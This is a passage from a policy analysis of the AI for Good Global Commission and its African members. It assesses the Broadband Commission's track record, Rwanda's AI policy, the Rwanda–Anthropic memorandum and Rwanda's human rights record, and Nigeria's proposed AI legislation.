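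A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if governments write it into their purchasing rules, as they have done with many standards for other equipment. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards organisation, told Stokel-Walker that standards also bring credibility and access to markets and make a company "more bankable". That may help a small African AI company, which cannot rely on a famous name with foreign customers.

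China has understood this better than most governments. According to Stokel-Walker, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the evaluation work. A new ITU group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) has Chinese leadership and will next meet in Hangzhou. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and Korean governments support another new group, which works on verifying the identity of AI agents. China's industry minister opened a session in person.

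Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained that ITU has become unknown to executives in the West. He said that in China "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

The UN classification on the Commission's website places China in the Global South, so by that definition part of the Global South already has real power over technical standards. That does not help Togo much, because a test system led from Beijing is no more likely to include Ewe than one led from San Francisco, unless somebody proposes the language and supplies the questions.

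Togo could propose this because it is an ITU member state with the right to submit proposals, and doing so would take fewer resources than most other routes to influence. ITU's temporary focus groups also admit outsiders without a fee. Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers working on African languages, could help write and check test questions. A group of perhaps five experts might get African languages into the evaluation system if they attended for several years. They would need to attend consistently because standards groups work through many drafts, and people who miss meetings tend to lose the argument. China can send dozens of engineers to these meetings, while a ministry with two AI specialists would struggle to spare one for a month.

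The result may be of limited use. The best-known AI benchmarks come from universities, companies and independent testers, and the leading American laboratories can go on ignoring ITU's. The lack of interest from Western companies that Taddei complains about leaves others more room to write the tests, but it also means that the companies whose chatbots Africans use may never use them. Purchasing rules are the most likely remedy. If several African health ministries refused to buy any chatbot that had not passed in local languages, at least the companies that wanted those contracts would have to have their chatbots tested.

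### Money

Most of the proposals above, including the travel and the missing studies, would need funding. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, a summary of discussions among companies, civil society and others, called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide (the gap between and within countries in the means to build and use AI).

The UN's main proposal is a global fund for AI. Guterres called for US$3 billion for it in New Delhi in February 2026, at the first major international AI summit held in the Global South. The South Centre traces the idea to an expert body that advised Guterres on AI, and then to a 2025 report on voluntary financing. The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable compute and local AI industries. Its stated aim is for every country to have "a minimum irreducible AI capacity".

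US$3 billion is not a large amount for this. Divided equally among the 134 countries of the developing bloc, it comes to a one-time payment of about US$22 million each. That could pay for a good national training programme or a modest cluster of AI chips, but not for the kind of data centre companies use to train their best models. A country would also still have to find the electricity and the technicians. A fund that concentrated on shared regional computing centres might achieve more, but countries would argue over where to put them.

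Baerbock told GZERO Media during the summit that AI is no cure-all for development and that even the most advanced tools cannot reach people without reliable internet or telecommunications. Money the fund spent on chips would not be available for connecting clinics.

At the 6 July press conference, a Swiss journalist asked Baerbock when the fund would start and how large it would be. She tied the fund to the wider reform of the UN and said it would not exist before September, when her presidency ended, but she expected it to be set up before the next Global Dialogue. She would not give a figure. She said that "money is hardly the challenge" in a world of billions and trillions, and that the main difficulty was spending it for everyone's benefit.

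That seems too optimistic. There is a lot of money in AI, but it belongs to companies and governments with their own plans for it, and the UN's proposed fund depends on voluntary contributions. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch, a major donor or an agreed sum. The next Dialogue is in May, so the fund has not yet missed a deadline. But Baerbock has left her post and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so the two people who promoted the fund most visibly will not be in office to raise the money.

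Receiving money also differs from having power over it. If the fund appears, its governing board will decide whether to buy chips for Nigeria or train civil servants in Nepal. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, divides its 24 board seats equally between developed and developing countries. There is no comparable public arrangement for the AI fund. African governments would do well to ask about this early, before donors have settled it among themselves. (The Africa AI Fund is a separate proposal for the continent.)

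The UN currently provides more knowledge than money. On the second day of the Dialogue, officials presented a survey that found 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of them involved more than one UN body, and there were far more tools and research products than training. A minister in a small government could need months to find out which initiatives might be useful. The UN has put them in a searchable online hub, which should help.

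Countries in the Global South differ in how much they can fund on their own. China can pay for engineers to attend standards meetings and for computing centres at home. India could afford to host the February summit. Togo and Namibia depend much more on what others offer and on the conditions attached.

### Where the Commission fits

The Commission gives its members a voice and may bring them closer to funding. It does not assess evidence or write standards, which are the other two kinds of power. It also has no rule-making power and no published budget. As a forum, it is much less fair than the Global Dialogue because most of the Global South is not represented on it.

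The Commission's advantage is that it includes company leaders. If Lamanauskas is right that company policies are now one of the main ways AI rules spread across borders, the people who set those policies are worth meeting. An executive from Google or Microsoft could order language tests next week, while the 193 governments in Baerbock's General Assembly could argue for years over a text on them.

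India obtained promises of this kind in February, when AI companies at the New Delhi summit made voluntary commitments that included better evaluation of their systems across languages and cultures. Progress is to be reported through an existing voluntary scheme. So a government from the Global South can get something specific from AI companies without a treaty. But India was hosting more than half a million people at the time, and the companies badly want Indian customers. The four African governments would have much less to offer.

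They would probably do best with requests that one company can grant alone at a modest cost. A minister could ask a company to publish scores for its chatbot's medical answers in Hausa or Kiswahili, or to contribute computing time to the UN's fund. Either would be easy to verify a year later. Everyone present would immediately agree to a request for "inclusive AI", but no one could verify whether it had been met.

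The Commission might also help with standards indirectly, because ITU runs both the Commission's secretariat and the groups that would write the tests. If the Commissioners asked for the evaluation system to include African languages, ITU's staff could pass the request to the right working group, whose experts would still have to write the tests. A company that had supported the request in July would find it awkward to oppose it in the autumn.

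A favour from a company is less secure than a right. If Microsoft offered free computing time to the university in Lomé, the offer could matter more to researchers there than anything Togo said at the Global Dialogue. But Microsoft could end it the following year, while Togo would keep its vote in the General Assembly.

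## The Broadband Commission as a precedent

The best available evidence on what the Commission might do for Africa is the record of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, an older body that Kagame also co-chaired. ITU and UNESCO founded it in May 2010 to make broadband a higher priority in international policy and extend it to every country, according to ITU's *Updates on the activities of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development*. Internet use in Africa has risen a lot since then, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise the Broadband Commission caused.

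### How it worked

ITEdgeNews reported in 2025 that Kagame led the Broadband Commission with Carlos Slim, the Mexican telecoms billionaire, alongside the heads of ITU and UNESCO. The roughly 50 other members were mostly company chiefs, ministers, regulators and experts from international agencies and universities.

The Broadband Commission published a *State of Broadband* report every year, and its working groups wrote about narrower subjects, such as access to smartphones and connections for small businesses. Munga counts more than 70 policy recommendations in 15 of the yearly reports.

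The Broadband Commission also set numbered advocacy targets. It began with four in 2011, added one on gender equality in 2013 and had seven by 2018, all with a deadline of 2025. It tracked progress in its yearly reports.

ISPreview's *ITU and UNESCO See Steady Progress on Global Broadband Targets* (2018) called the Broadband Commission's goals "soft political targets" because the Commission could not enforce them. One target was for every country to have a funded broadband plan. Between 2021 and 2022, the number of countries with a plan fell from 165 to 155 as some governments let theirs expire. The next report recorded the lower number, but there was almost no other consequence.

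### The seven targets

The wording of the targets and the older results in the table come from the Broadband Commission's *Achieving the 2025 Advocacy Targets*. Most of the results for 2025 come from ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), and the global results for 2026 come from a November press release by ITU (2026). The African figures for 2026 come from AfriqueITNews' *Connectivité : L'Afrique reste la région la moins connectée au monde* (2026), and the African prices come from Nairametrics (2025).

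| Target for 2025 | World | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every country has a funded broadband plan or an equivalent | Missed on the 2022 count (155 countries) | No regional count |
| 2. Basic broadband costs less than 2% of average monthly income in low- and middle-income countries | Missed: about four in ten of these countries met it in 2025, for mobile or fixed broadband | Missed: 4.2% for mobile and 15% for fixed in 2024 |
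| 3. 75% of the world is online, 65% in low- and middle-income countries and 35% in the least developed countries | Narrowly missed: 74% of the world and 34% in the least developed countries in 2025 | No separate target: 36% in 2025, 42% in 2026 |
| 4. 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Unknown: only eight countries reported overall skill levels | Almost certainly missed |
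| 5. 40% of people use digital financial services | Met: 64% of people aged 15 and over in 2021 | No regional figure |
| 6. Connectivity of small businesses improves by 50% | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7. Women and men are equal across all the targets | Missed: women's rate of internet use was 92% of men's in 2025 | Missed: 78% of men's in 2025 |

#### Getting people online

The Broadband Commission called its third target "get everyone online", but the goal was 75 per cent of the world. ITU's first estimate for 2025 was just short of that, at 74 per cent, with 2.2 billion people offline. By 2026 the share online was 76 per cent, so the world reached the goal about a year late.

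The target was less useful for Africa. The closest thing to an African goal was the 35 per cent target for the least developed countries, a UN category that includes Rwanda and Togo but not Nigeria or Namibia. In 2025, 36 per cent of Africans were online, just above that target but far below the 65 per cent target for all low- and middle-income countries. Progress in India or Indonesia can also raise a global average, and the world came within one percentage point of its goal while nearly two-thirds of Africans were offline.

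The newest African figure, 42 per cent, probably does not mean that Africa gained six percentage points in a year. ITU revises its estimates as countries send in new data. Its 2024 edition put Africa at 38 per cent and the 2025 edition at 36, though there is no reason to think that Africans were going offline. It is safer to compare years within one edition, and the 2026 edition has Africa rising from 27 per cent in 2020 to 42 per cent. (ITU's Africa region leaves out Egypt, Morocco and several other countries, which it groups with the Arab States.)

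The average also hides a large urban-rural gap. In 2026, 52 per cent of Africans in urban areas were online, compared with 23 per cent in rural areas.

#### Price

The target allows a basic broadband plan to cost up to 2 per cent of average monthly income. In Africa, the median price of a mobile plan with two gigabytes of data was 4.2 per cent in 2024, and mobile data was less affordable there than in any other ITU region. At that rate, someone earning half the average income would spend more than 8 per cent of their income on the plan.

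In the least developed countries, the median was 6.1 per cent in 2026. That doesn't show that prices have risen, because in 2025 ITU began pricing a larger, five-gigabyte plan. The small island states and the landlocked developing countries (including Rwanda) each met the 2 per cent target as a group for the first time in 2026.

#### Skills and small businesses

There is too little data to tell whether the world met the targets on skills and small businesses. By 2025 only 48 countries had given ITU comparable data on skills, and only eight of them had reported overall skill levels. Most low- and middle-income countries lack data on how many of their businesses are online.

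Africa almost certainly missed the skills target anyway. ITU counts people as having basic skills if they have recently done at least one task in each of five areas. The tasks include changing a privacy setting and sending a message with a file attached, and most of them require the internet, which most Africans did not use in 2025.

A target without data puts little pressure on anyone. A minister has to explain mobile data prices that are twice the agreed limit, but not a shortfall in digital skills that the country has never measured.

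#### Digital payments and the gender gap

The world clearly met only the target on digital payments. Mobile money was already growing in Africa before the Broadband Commission existed. Kenya's M-Pesa, which lets people send money by phone, started in 2007. The Commission added its payments target about a decade later, so the Commission probably deserves little credit for mobile money's success.

The gender gap in internet use narrowed more in Africa than globally, though it is still wider there than in any other region. African women's rate of internet use rose from 70 per cent of men's in 2019 to 78 per cent in 2025, while the global ratio stayed at 92 per cent. In 2026, 45 per cent of African men and 38 per cent of African women were online, a ratio of about 84 per cent.

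### Giga

Munga credits the Broadband Commission with seeding Giga, an ITU and UNICEF project to connect schools to the internet. Giga is probably the commission's most tangible product.

Giga maps schools and their internet connections so that a government can see which schools are offline and estimate the cost of connecting them. The education ministry can then ask operators to bid for hundreds of schools together, which should get a better price than each head teacher could get alone. In a village where few people can afford data, the school may have the only reliable connection.

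It is hard to say how much Giga has achieved in individual African countries. Mapping a school is much easier than connecting it to the internet, and a connected school can go offline if nobody pays the monthly bill. The most useful figures for a country like Togo would be how many schools Giga helped to connect, what they pay, and how many are still online two years later.

### Three readings of the record

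At the launch of the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva, Kagame said the Broadband Commission had "actually delivered results in the sense that every continent witnessed more connectivity", including Africa, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Benioff hoped the new body would have a similar impact.

Munga is more critical, writing that the Broadband Commission missed several of its more ambitious targets and that drawing attention to an issue is different from closing a gap. Stokel-Walker sees the commission as an illustration of "the limits of voluntary initiatives", since a quarter of the world was still offline after 15 years of advocacy.

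They mostly agree about the facts, but Kagame compares the present with 2010, while the other two compare it with the goal. Kagame's standard is very easy to meet, because a continent can gain connectivity and still fall further behind. Using ITU data, the Internet Society's *Moving the Needle on Universal and Meaningful Access* reports that internet use rose from around 24 to 35 per cent in Africa between 2019 and 2025, and from 53.9 to 73.6 per cent worldwide. Africa's growth was faster in proportion to where it started, but its gap with the world average widened from about 30 to nearly 39 percentage points.

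### Did the Broadband Commission cause the rise?

More people would have gone online after 2010 even without the Broadband Commission. Internet use was already rising quickly, smartphones were getting cheaper, and mobile operators such as MTN could earn money by extending their networks. In 2014 about half of Africans outside the Mediterranean countries lived beyond the reach of mobile broadband. By 2019 the share had fallen to a quarter, and the figure for the whole continent is now 9 per cent, according to GSMA data in allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

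Kagame's point that connectivity rose on every continent is weak evidence that the Broadband Commission had an effect. Europe and North America also gained users, and they had little need for a UN advisory body's guidance on broadband. A rise on every continent suggests shared causes, such as cheaper phones. The evidence would be stronger if connectivity had risen fastest in the countries that followed the Commission's advice.

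Stokel-Walker's conclusion has a similar problem. The number of people still offline does not show how many would have been offline without the Broadband Commission, or whether a binding agreement would have connected more of them. Even if a treaty had obliged Togo to connect every village, Togo would still have needed the money to do so.

Better evidence would start with a specific recommendation. Suppose the Broadband Commission advised governments to stop taxing cheap smartphones, and Togo's finance ministry cited the advice when it abolished its tax. Suppose also that neighbouring Benin had similar incomes and network coverage but kept its tax. If smartphone ownership then rose much faster in Togo, the advice probably contributed. A dozen such cases would be fairly convincing, but a single case could be a coincidence, since Togo might have abolished the tax anyway or a new operator might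 have started selling phones on credit.

Comparing countries that have broadband plans with those that don't would be easier but less informative, because the governments that write plans may be the ones that care most about the internet and would have invested in it anyway.

There is better evidence that the Broadband Commission influenced how people measure the problem. In November 2026, after the deadline had passed, ITU was still judging prices against the 2 per cent limit and called it "widely recognized". A consumer group in Lagos or a regulator in Windhoek can use that number in an argument with an operator. This is a real but modest achievement for an advisory body, and it has not made data affordable for most Africans.

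Operators also have less reason to solve the remaining problems by themselves. According to GSMA figures published in November by allAfrica (2026), mobile broadband covers 92 per cent of Africans, but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on their own device. (ITU's 42 per cent is higher partly because it includes people who borrow a phone or use a computer.) The GSMA attributes low usage to the cost of devices, a lack of digital skills and a shortage of relevant local content, none of which more masts would fix.

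### What the Commission has copied

The AI for Good Global Commission keeps much of the Broadband Commission's design. As before, Kagame co-chairs with a business leader, the head of ITU serves alongside them, and following the body's advice is voluntary. UNESCO has a smaller role, with a seat for its director-general but no part in founding the body. The founding members include no university academics.

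On its *About Us* page, the AI for Good Global Commission describes the Broadband Commission's work as one of its "proven foundations" and credits it with tracking progress, shaping policy debates and mobilising investment. "Proven" is too strong, at least for the claim about investment. The AI commission also says it will use international data and benchmarking, but by early December 2026 it had not published any measurable targets or promised a yearly progress report.

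The AI for Good Global Commission may still set targets. The Broadband Commission set its first targets in 2011, a year after it began, and the AI commission would match that pace if it set some at the 2027 summit.

African Commissioners have an interest in pressing for targets that avoid the weaknesses of the old ones. A target for AI access should have a separate figure for Africa or for low-income countries, so that progress in Asia cannot hide a lack of progress in Togo. It should also use something people can already measure, for example chatbots' scores on medical questions in African languages. The Commission could set a date, such as 2030, for those scores to match the English ones.

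## Rwanda and Paul Kagame's co-chairmanship

Kagame is better placed than any other African Commissioner to put such targets on the agenda because he co-chairs the Commission with Benioff. Rwanda is a surprising country for a co-chair to come from, with about 14 million people and an economy less than a tenth the size of Nigeria's. Benioff's company, Salesforce, has annual revenue more than twice Rwanda's GDP.

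### Why Rwanda has the post

There is no public explanation of the choice, but Kagame was probably chosen mostly for his experience. By July 2026 he had co-chaired the Broadband Commission for 16 years, so he and ITU's staff already knew how to work together. KT Press' *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’* quotes him as saying in Geneva, "I thought I needed to take a break," and reports that he considered the new task too good to refuse.

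Kagame also led the African Union from 2018 to 2019, the East African Community from 2018 to 2021 and the Commonwealth from 2022 to 2024, according to ITU's *Co-Chair — H.E. President Paul Kagame*. He still chairs the board of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital technology and set up an Africa AI Council in 2025.

Few politicians can offer this continuity. Kagame has been president since 2000, while a minister from Togo or Estonia might change jobs several times in 16 years. His long rule is also part of the human rights objection to him. Rwanda's small size may also have helped, since no other government sees it as a rival in AI.

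Rwanda also regularly hosts meetings of this kind. In April 2025 it held the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, which produced the Africa Declaration on AI and a proposal for the Africa AI Fund. By bringing ministers and company leaders to Kigali, the government showed that it can do much of a co-chair's job, though the summit is weaker evidence that it can get anything built afterwards.

### AI policy at home

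Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023. iAfrica calls Rwanda the first African country with a comprehensive AI policy, though Mauritius had published an AI strategy in 2018. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation and the utilities regulator, RURA, developed the policy with help from a German aid programme and two other organisations. The policy aims to make Rwanda "a global center for AI research and innovation", according to the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Background*.

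The policy was short of money at the start. It needed US$76.5 million over five years, of which the government had funded or budgeted at least US$1.2 million, allAfrica reported in 2023. *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* (Njoya, 2026) reports that the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme under the ICT ministry, has since secured about US$17 million. Even if all of that counted towards the policy, it would cover less than a quarter of the US$76.5 million, and the five years are more than half over.

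On 8 June 2026, a month before the Commission's launch, Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to take over from an AI office inside the ICT ministry. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that Rwanda needed the agency because several institutions were doing useful work on AI but none had a mandate to lead it nationally. She also cited five problems: slow implementation, too little usable data, too little computing infrastructure, a shortage of talent, and a lack of investment.

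The agency is still taking shape. Kagame appointed its heads of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships on 27 October, according to allAfrica, and it is too early to expect results from them. The operations chief, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the AI Scaling Hub and spent five years at Smart Africa, so he knows both the national programme and Kagame's continental one.

The agency's mandate covers ethics and safety as well as investment and industry growth. These aims could conflict, because officials who need to attract an AI company have a reason to be lenient with it. Ingabire said the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali would not be replaced. The centre works on governance and tests new regulation, so some of that work may stay separate from the search for investors.

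In an opinion piece that allAfrica carried in June, Carl Mabuka described looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. Mabuka could think of only two people, and both were fully booked for the year. This is only one person's account, but it fits the minister's description of the talent shortage. It also suggests that Kagame could make a modest request of the Commission's AI companies, to train 20 Rwandans to do this work.

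Most Rwandans cannot use a chatbot directly yet. About 34 per cent of the population was online at the start of 2025, according to CIPESA's *Universal Periodic Review*, a submission on digital rights. Public services that use AI can still help people who are offline. In Geneva, Kagame gave the example of the Health Intelligence Center, which analyses current data to predict outbreaks. If it correctly predicts a malaria outbreak, a village can receive medicine in time even if no one there owns a smartphone.

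### What Kagame said in Geneva

Kagame gave a speech at the summit on 8 July and marked the Commission's launch in a public conversation with Benioff, which Bogdan-Martin moderated. According to allAfrica, he said there that "neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver" what the world expects.

Kagame's principle is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how to divide the work. For a medical chatbot in Kinyarwanda, a company would have to supply the model, and the health ministry would have to give access to clinics and nurses who could check the answers. Someone would also have to pay for the checking, and the principle does not settle who. The Commission would be more useful if its members discussed such questions.

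In his speech, Kagame said that by 2050 Africa "will have the largest, fastest-growing workforce in the world", allAfrica reported. He is right that it will be the fastest-growing, but whether it will be the largest depends on the comparison. The UN projects that Africa will have about 2.5 billion people in 2050 and Asia more than five billion, so Africa should have more workers than India or China but not Asia as a whole.

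Kagame used the projection to argue for investment in young Africans who are already developing AI products. A large workforce does not guarantee investment, since companies also need reliable electricity and customers who can pay. But the projection supports his broader claim that, for AI to serve humanity, "we must get it right in Africa and everywhere else", because about a quarter of humanity will live in Africa by 2050.

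Kagame also set out three priorities for governments: digital infrastructure, education and skills, and governance that people can trust. *Kagame Sets Out Three Priorities to Make AI Work for Everyone* (Mwasa, 2026) quotes him as saying that Africans were "no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology".

The two co-chairs described the Commission differently. Benioff called it "a conversation" rather than a regulatory or rulemaking body. Kagame said in remarks on his website that "the objective isn't just to have a conversation" and called for "tangible and practical outcomes". These statements are compatible, because a body without rules can still agree on projects. But if Kagame proposes numerical targets or yearly reports on what companies have done, Benioff may have had something looser in mind.

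### What a co-chair can do

The Commission's *Strategic Overview* names the co-chairs but does not list their powers. In practice, a co-chair like Kagame can usually influence what a body discusses, bring people together between meetings and speak publicly on its behalf.

The agenda is probably the most useful of these. At a yearly meeting, 44 people could easily run out of time before reaching a subject like the concentration of computing power. Kagame could ask ITU to put that subject first and to circulate figures beforehand on what an hour of computing costs a university in Kigali. The companies could still refuse a discount, but they would have to respond to the figures in front of the other Commissioners.

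Most company leaders will take a call from a head of state who also co-chairs a UN commission, so Kagame could bring Nvidia, MTN and the three African ministers together in Kigali in February to work on one project, then present it at the summit in July. Nothing in the public documents appears to prevent this. The full Commission would also find it much easier to endorse a proposal already backed by a company and a government.

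Speaking for the Commission is harder, since Kagame shares the role with Benioff and cannot commit the other members to anything. He also has no mandate to speak for Africa, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would be unlikely to accept him as its representative. On 26 June, less than two weeks before the launch, it brought a case against Rwanda at the International Court of Justice over the conflict in eastern Congo. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Rwanda* (2026) describes Rwanda's support for and control over the M23 armed group there. Rwanda's government rejects the attempt to treat M23 and the Rwandan army as one actor, according to The New Times' *Rwanda rejects HRW allegations in selective DR Congo report*.

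Several basic facts about the post are not public, including the length of the "initial term", whether the co-chairs can renew it and who would choose their successors. It is also unclear whether both co-chairs must approve a call to action. If they must, Kagame can block a text that leaves out Africa, and Benioff can block one that would place too many demands on companies.

The length of the term affects what Kagame should try first. In one year he might get a target adopted, while four or five years would let him return to the companies and ask what they had done about it. He stayed on the Broadband Commission for 16 years, so he may serve well beyond the initial term here too.

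### The agreement with Anthropic

On 17 February 2026, Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Jack Clark holds Anthropic's seat on the Commission.

The memorandum covers three areas, according to Anthropic:

- **Health:** Anthropic will support the health ministry's work on eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and maternal deaths.
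- **Government software:** Public-sector developers get Claude and Claude Code, a programming tool, along with training and credits to pay for use of the models.
- **Education:** The memorandum formalises a 2025 agreement that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants, and a Claude-based learning companion in eight African countries.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Rwandan government's gives the value of the credits or the price Rwanda will pay once they run out. The agreement sets no fixed numerical targets, according to The New Times' *Rwanda-Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains*. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told the newspaper that they would measure success against Rwanda's own development goals. This respects the government's priorities but will make the results hard to interpret. For example, maternal deaths could fall because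 of new clinics or better roads, and the national figure would not show what Claude had contributed.

The case for such ties is that they produce practical results. A teacher with a licence for an AI tool can use it to prepare lessons now, while a call to action might take years to have any effect. Rwanda cannot train a leading AI model itself, so it has to work with an organisation that can. Its officials will also learn where the tools fail, for example if Claude misreads a nurse's notes in Kinyarwanda. Kagame could then bring a specific problem to the Commission instead of a general complaint about African languages.

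The agreement came before the Commission, which therefore can't take credit for it. Rwanda's ministry got it by dealing directly with the company. A government doesn't need a seat on the Commission to negotiate such an agreement, though the co-chairmanship may make Rwanda's next one easier to get.

The objection is that a government that relies on a supplier will find it harder to criticise or leave it. Suppose Rwanda's developers spend three years building a malaria-reporting system around Claude. When the memorandum expires in early 2029, the ministry must either pay Anthropic's price or spend months moving the system to another model. If the Commission were discussing prices or independent tests that year, Kagame would be co-chairing the discussion while his government negotiated with one of the companies taking part.

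*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, promises "strong country ownership", and Anthropic's announcement also mentions local autonomy. Neither explains how Rwanda would switch suppliers. The government could protect itself by publishing the full terms, building software that works with more than one company's models, and keeping its own test questions in Kinyarwanda. Rwanda's dependence on Anthropic is probably small for now, because the known commitments are small. It would become serious if hospitals or tax offices could no longer work without Claude.

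The government has more leverage over MTN and Bharti than over Anthropic. MTN and Bharti run Rwanda's two main mobile networks, which RURA regulates, while Rwanda is a tiny market for Anthropic.

### The human rights objection

A co-chair's job includes raising the problems of people whom AI may harm, but Kagame's government has a poor record of letting such people speak. Freedom House, an American democracy group, gives Rwanda 34 points out of 100 in *Freedom on the Net 2025* and rates it "Not Free". It reports that Rwandans routinely censor themselves online and that the government continues to imprison its online critics. In October 2024, for example, a court sentenced a YouTube user to seven years on charges that included genocide denial and spreading false information.

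Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Rwanda* (2025) says few independent opposition parties or journalists remain active after years of threats, suspicious deaths and prosecutions. Kagame won the 2024 election with 99 per cent of the vote.

Two cases from this year involve YouTube. Aimable Karasira, a former academic who criticised the government on the platform, died in custody in May on the day he was due to leave prison. The Civicus Monitor's *Authorities continue crackdown on digital commentators as imprisoned YouTube-based critic dies mysteriously* (2026) calls the circumstances highly questionable. That month, prosecutors accused two journalists of "publishing rumors" after they reported on a detention centre in Kigali. Human Rights Watch's *Two More Journalists Arrested in Rwanda* (2026) also describes their case.

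*Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network of X accounts that used AI to support Kagame and his party. Polity's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024) reported that the researchers had identified at least 464 accounts, which had produced more than 650,000 messages since January 2024. Many of the messages flooded discussions of an investigation into a journalist's suspicious death. The pattern shows coordination, but it does not by itself prove that the government ran the accounts.

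The best-documented change in surveillance is a set of rules that RURA, which had helped develop the AI policy, issued in August 2024. They require anyone registering a SIM card to undergo a biometric check and mobile companies to keep the registration data for ten years. The rules may reduce fraud, but they also make it much harder to use a phone anonymously.

De Montjoye (2023), in *Join Us or Die*, a Human Rights Watch report, adds surveillance and violence against Rwandans abroad.

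Rwanda's government disputes much of this. Its spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, said Human Rights Watch presented "a distorted picture of Rwanda that only exists in their imagination", according to the Taipei Times (2023). When journalists linked Rwanda to Pegasus, phone spyware made by an Israeli company, Vincent Biruta, then foreign minister, denied that the government had it. Biruta called the method "dubious" because experts had examined only 0.1 per cent of the phone numbers on the leaked list, The New Times reported. This is a reasonable criticism of the list, but later investigations found more Rwandan targets, including exiled opposition figures and government officials, according to Freedom House.

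Rwanda also takes part in the UN's regular human rights review. It received 286 recommendations in the latest round and supported 87 per cent of them, according to the Government of Rwanda's *Rwanda Completes Its Fourth Universal Periodic Review* (2026). The UN Human Rights Council adopted the outcome in Geneva on 30 June, eight days before Kagame launched the Commission in the same city. By supporting a recommendation, the government promises to carry it out, and it will take some years to see how many of these promises it keeps.

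The record matters for the Commission partly because it affects what anyone can learn about AI in Rwanda. If a government system wrongly removed 500 poor families from a list for free health insurance, a local journalist in a country with a free press might find the families and publish the story. A Rwandan journalist would have to consider whether prosecutors might call it a rumour. If the story went unpublished, the Commissioners could hear that the system worked well, and even Kagame might not know otherwise.

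The objection is weaker on some subjects than on others. Kagame can argue for cheaper computing or better Kinyarwanda models as well as any other president, and Rwandans who disagree with him would benefit too. But he would be a poor choice to lead a discussion of facial recognition, biometric databases or AI-made propaganda. Another Commissioner could chair those discussions, if the Commission's unpublished procedures allow it.

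## Nigeria and its minister Bosun Tijani

Unlike Rwanda, Nigeria has a market that AI companies would be sorry to lose. It has more than 230 million people, about one in six Africans. Its Commissioner is Bosun Tijani, the minister of communications, innovation and digital economy. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala is also Nigerian, but she sits for the WTO. Tijani's ministry proposed a bill to regulate AI. If it becomes law, it may give Nigeria more power over AI companies than its seat on the Commission does.

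### Tijani and the 2027 election

Tijani is unusually well connected at ITU. According to ITU's *H.E. Dr ‘Bosun Tijani*, he chairs the agency's Council for 2026 and co-chairs the advisory body on submarine cables. He has therefore already helped lead an ITU advisory group to a usable result, and he probably knows many of the officials who work on the Commission. Before entering government in 2023, he ran Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB), a technology centre he co-founded in Lagos that also works in Kenya, Rwanda and Namibia.

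Tijani was still minister on 3 November 2026, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported on a speech he had given. He is less certain to be minister when the Commission next meets. Nigeria votes in early 2027, and the next presidential term starts on 29 May. After the last two elections, new ministers took office only in late August, even in 2019, when the sitting president had won. If that happens again and the summit is in July, Nigeria may have no communications minister to send.

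Two of Tijani's colleagues, the ministers of foreign affairs and power, have already resigned to further their political careers, and President Bola Tinubu swore in their replacements on 8 June, according to allAfrica's *President Tinubu Swears in Minister of Power* (2026). As with the other ministers on the commission, it is unclear whether a successor would get Tijani's seat if he left. He could reduce this risk by having his civil servants work with the secretariat now, so that a Nigerian proposal does not depend on him.

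### What the AI bill would require

Munga names Nigeria among the first African countries to move from AI strategies to binding law. The most advanced proposal is the Nigerian National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025). Much of it concerns electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services, but sections 63 to 77 deal with AI.

Anyone who develops, deploys or uses an AI system would have to make sure that it is fair, explainable, safe and under human oversight. Someone specific would have to answer for the results, and people would need a way to contest decisions. The bill adds duties for "artificial intelligence agents", by which it means the people and companies behind a system rather than autonomous software. They would have to:

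- assess and manage the system's risks
- tell users what it does and where its limits are
- guard against discrimination
- keep records that an independent auditor can check
- allow human intervention where the system could seriously affect people's rights

The duties depend on the level of risk and on the company's resources, so a three-person start-up in Ibadan would not face the same demands as Google. Under the 2025 text, the regulator defines the risk levels with the minister's approval.

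Adaramola writes in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* that the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) would be the regulator. It could demand documents, require audits, suspend systems that pose serious risks and order companies to compensate people they have harmed. It could also fine a company up to ₦10 million (about US$7,300) or 2 per cent of its annual revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. A company that earns ₦100 billion a year there could be fined up to ₦2 billion (about US$1.5 million).

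A separate proposal, the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, is harsher on foreign companies. Those that train AI models on Nigerian data would have to pay 2 per cent of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund and store Nigerian users' data in the country. The bill responds to a real grievance, since Nigerians' speech and writing help to improve products that foreign companies sell. But Adaramola points out that it may conflict with the existing data protection law, which allows transfers abroad without a regulator's prior approval. It could also provoke the United States, since President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminate against American companies.

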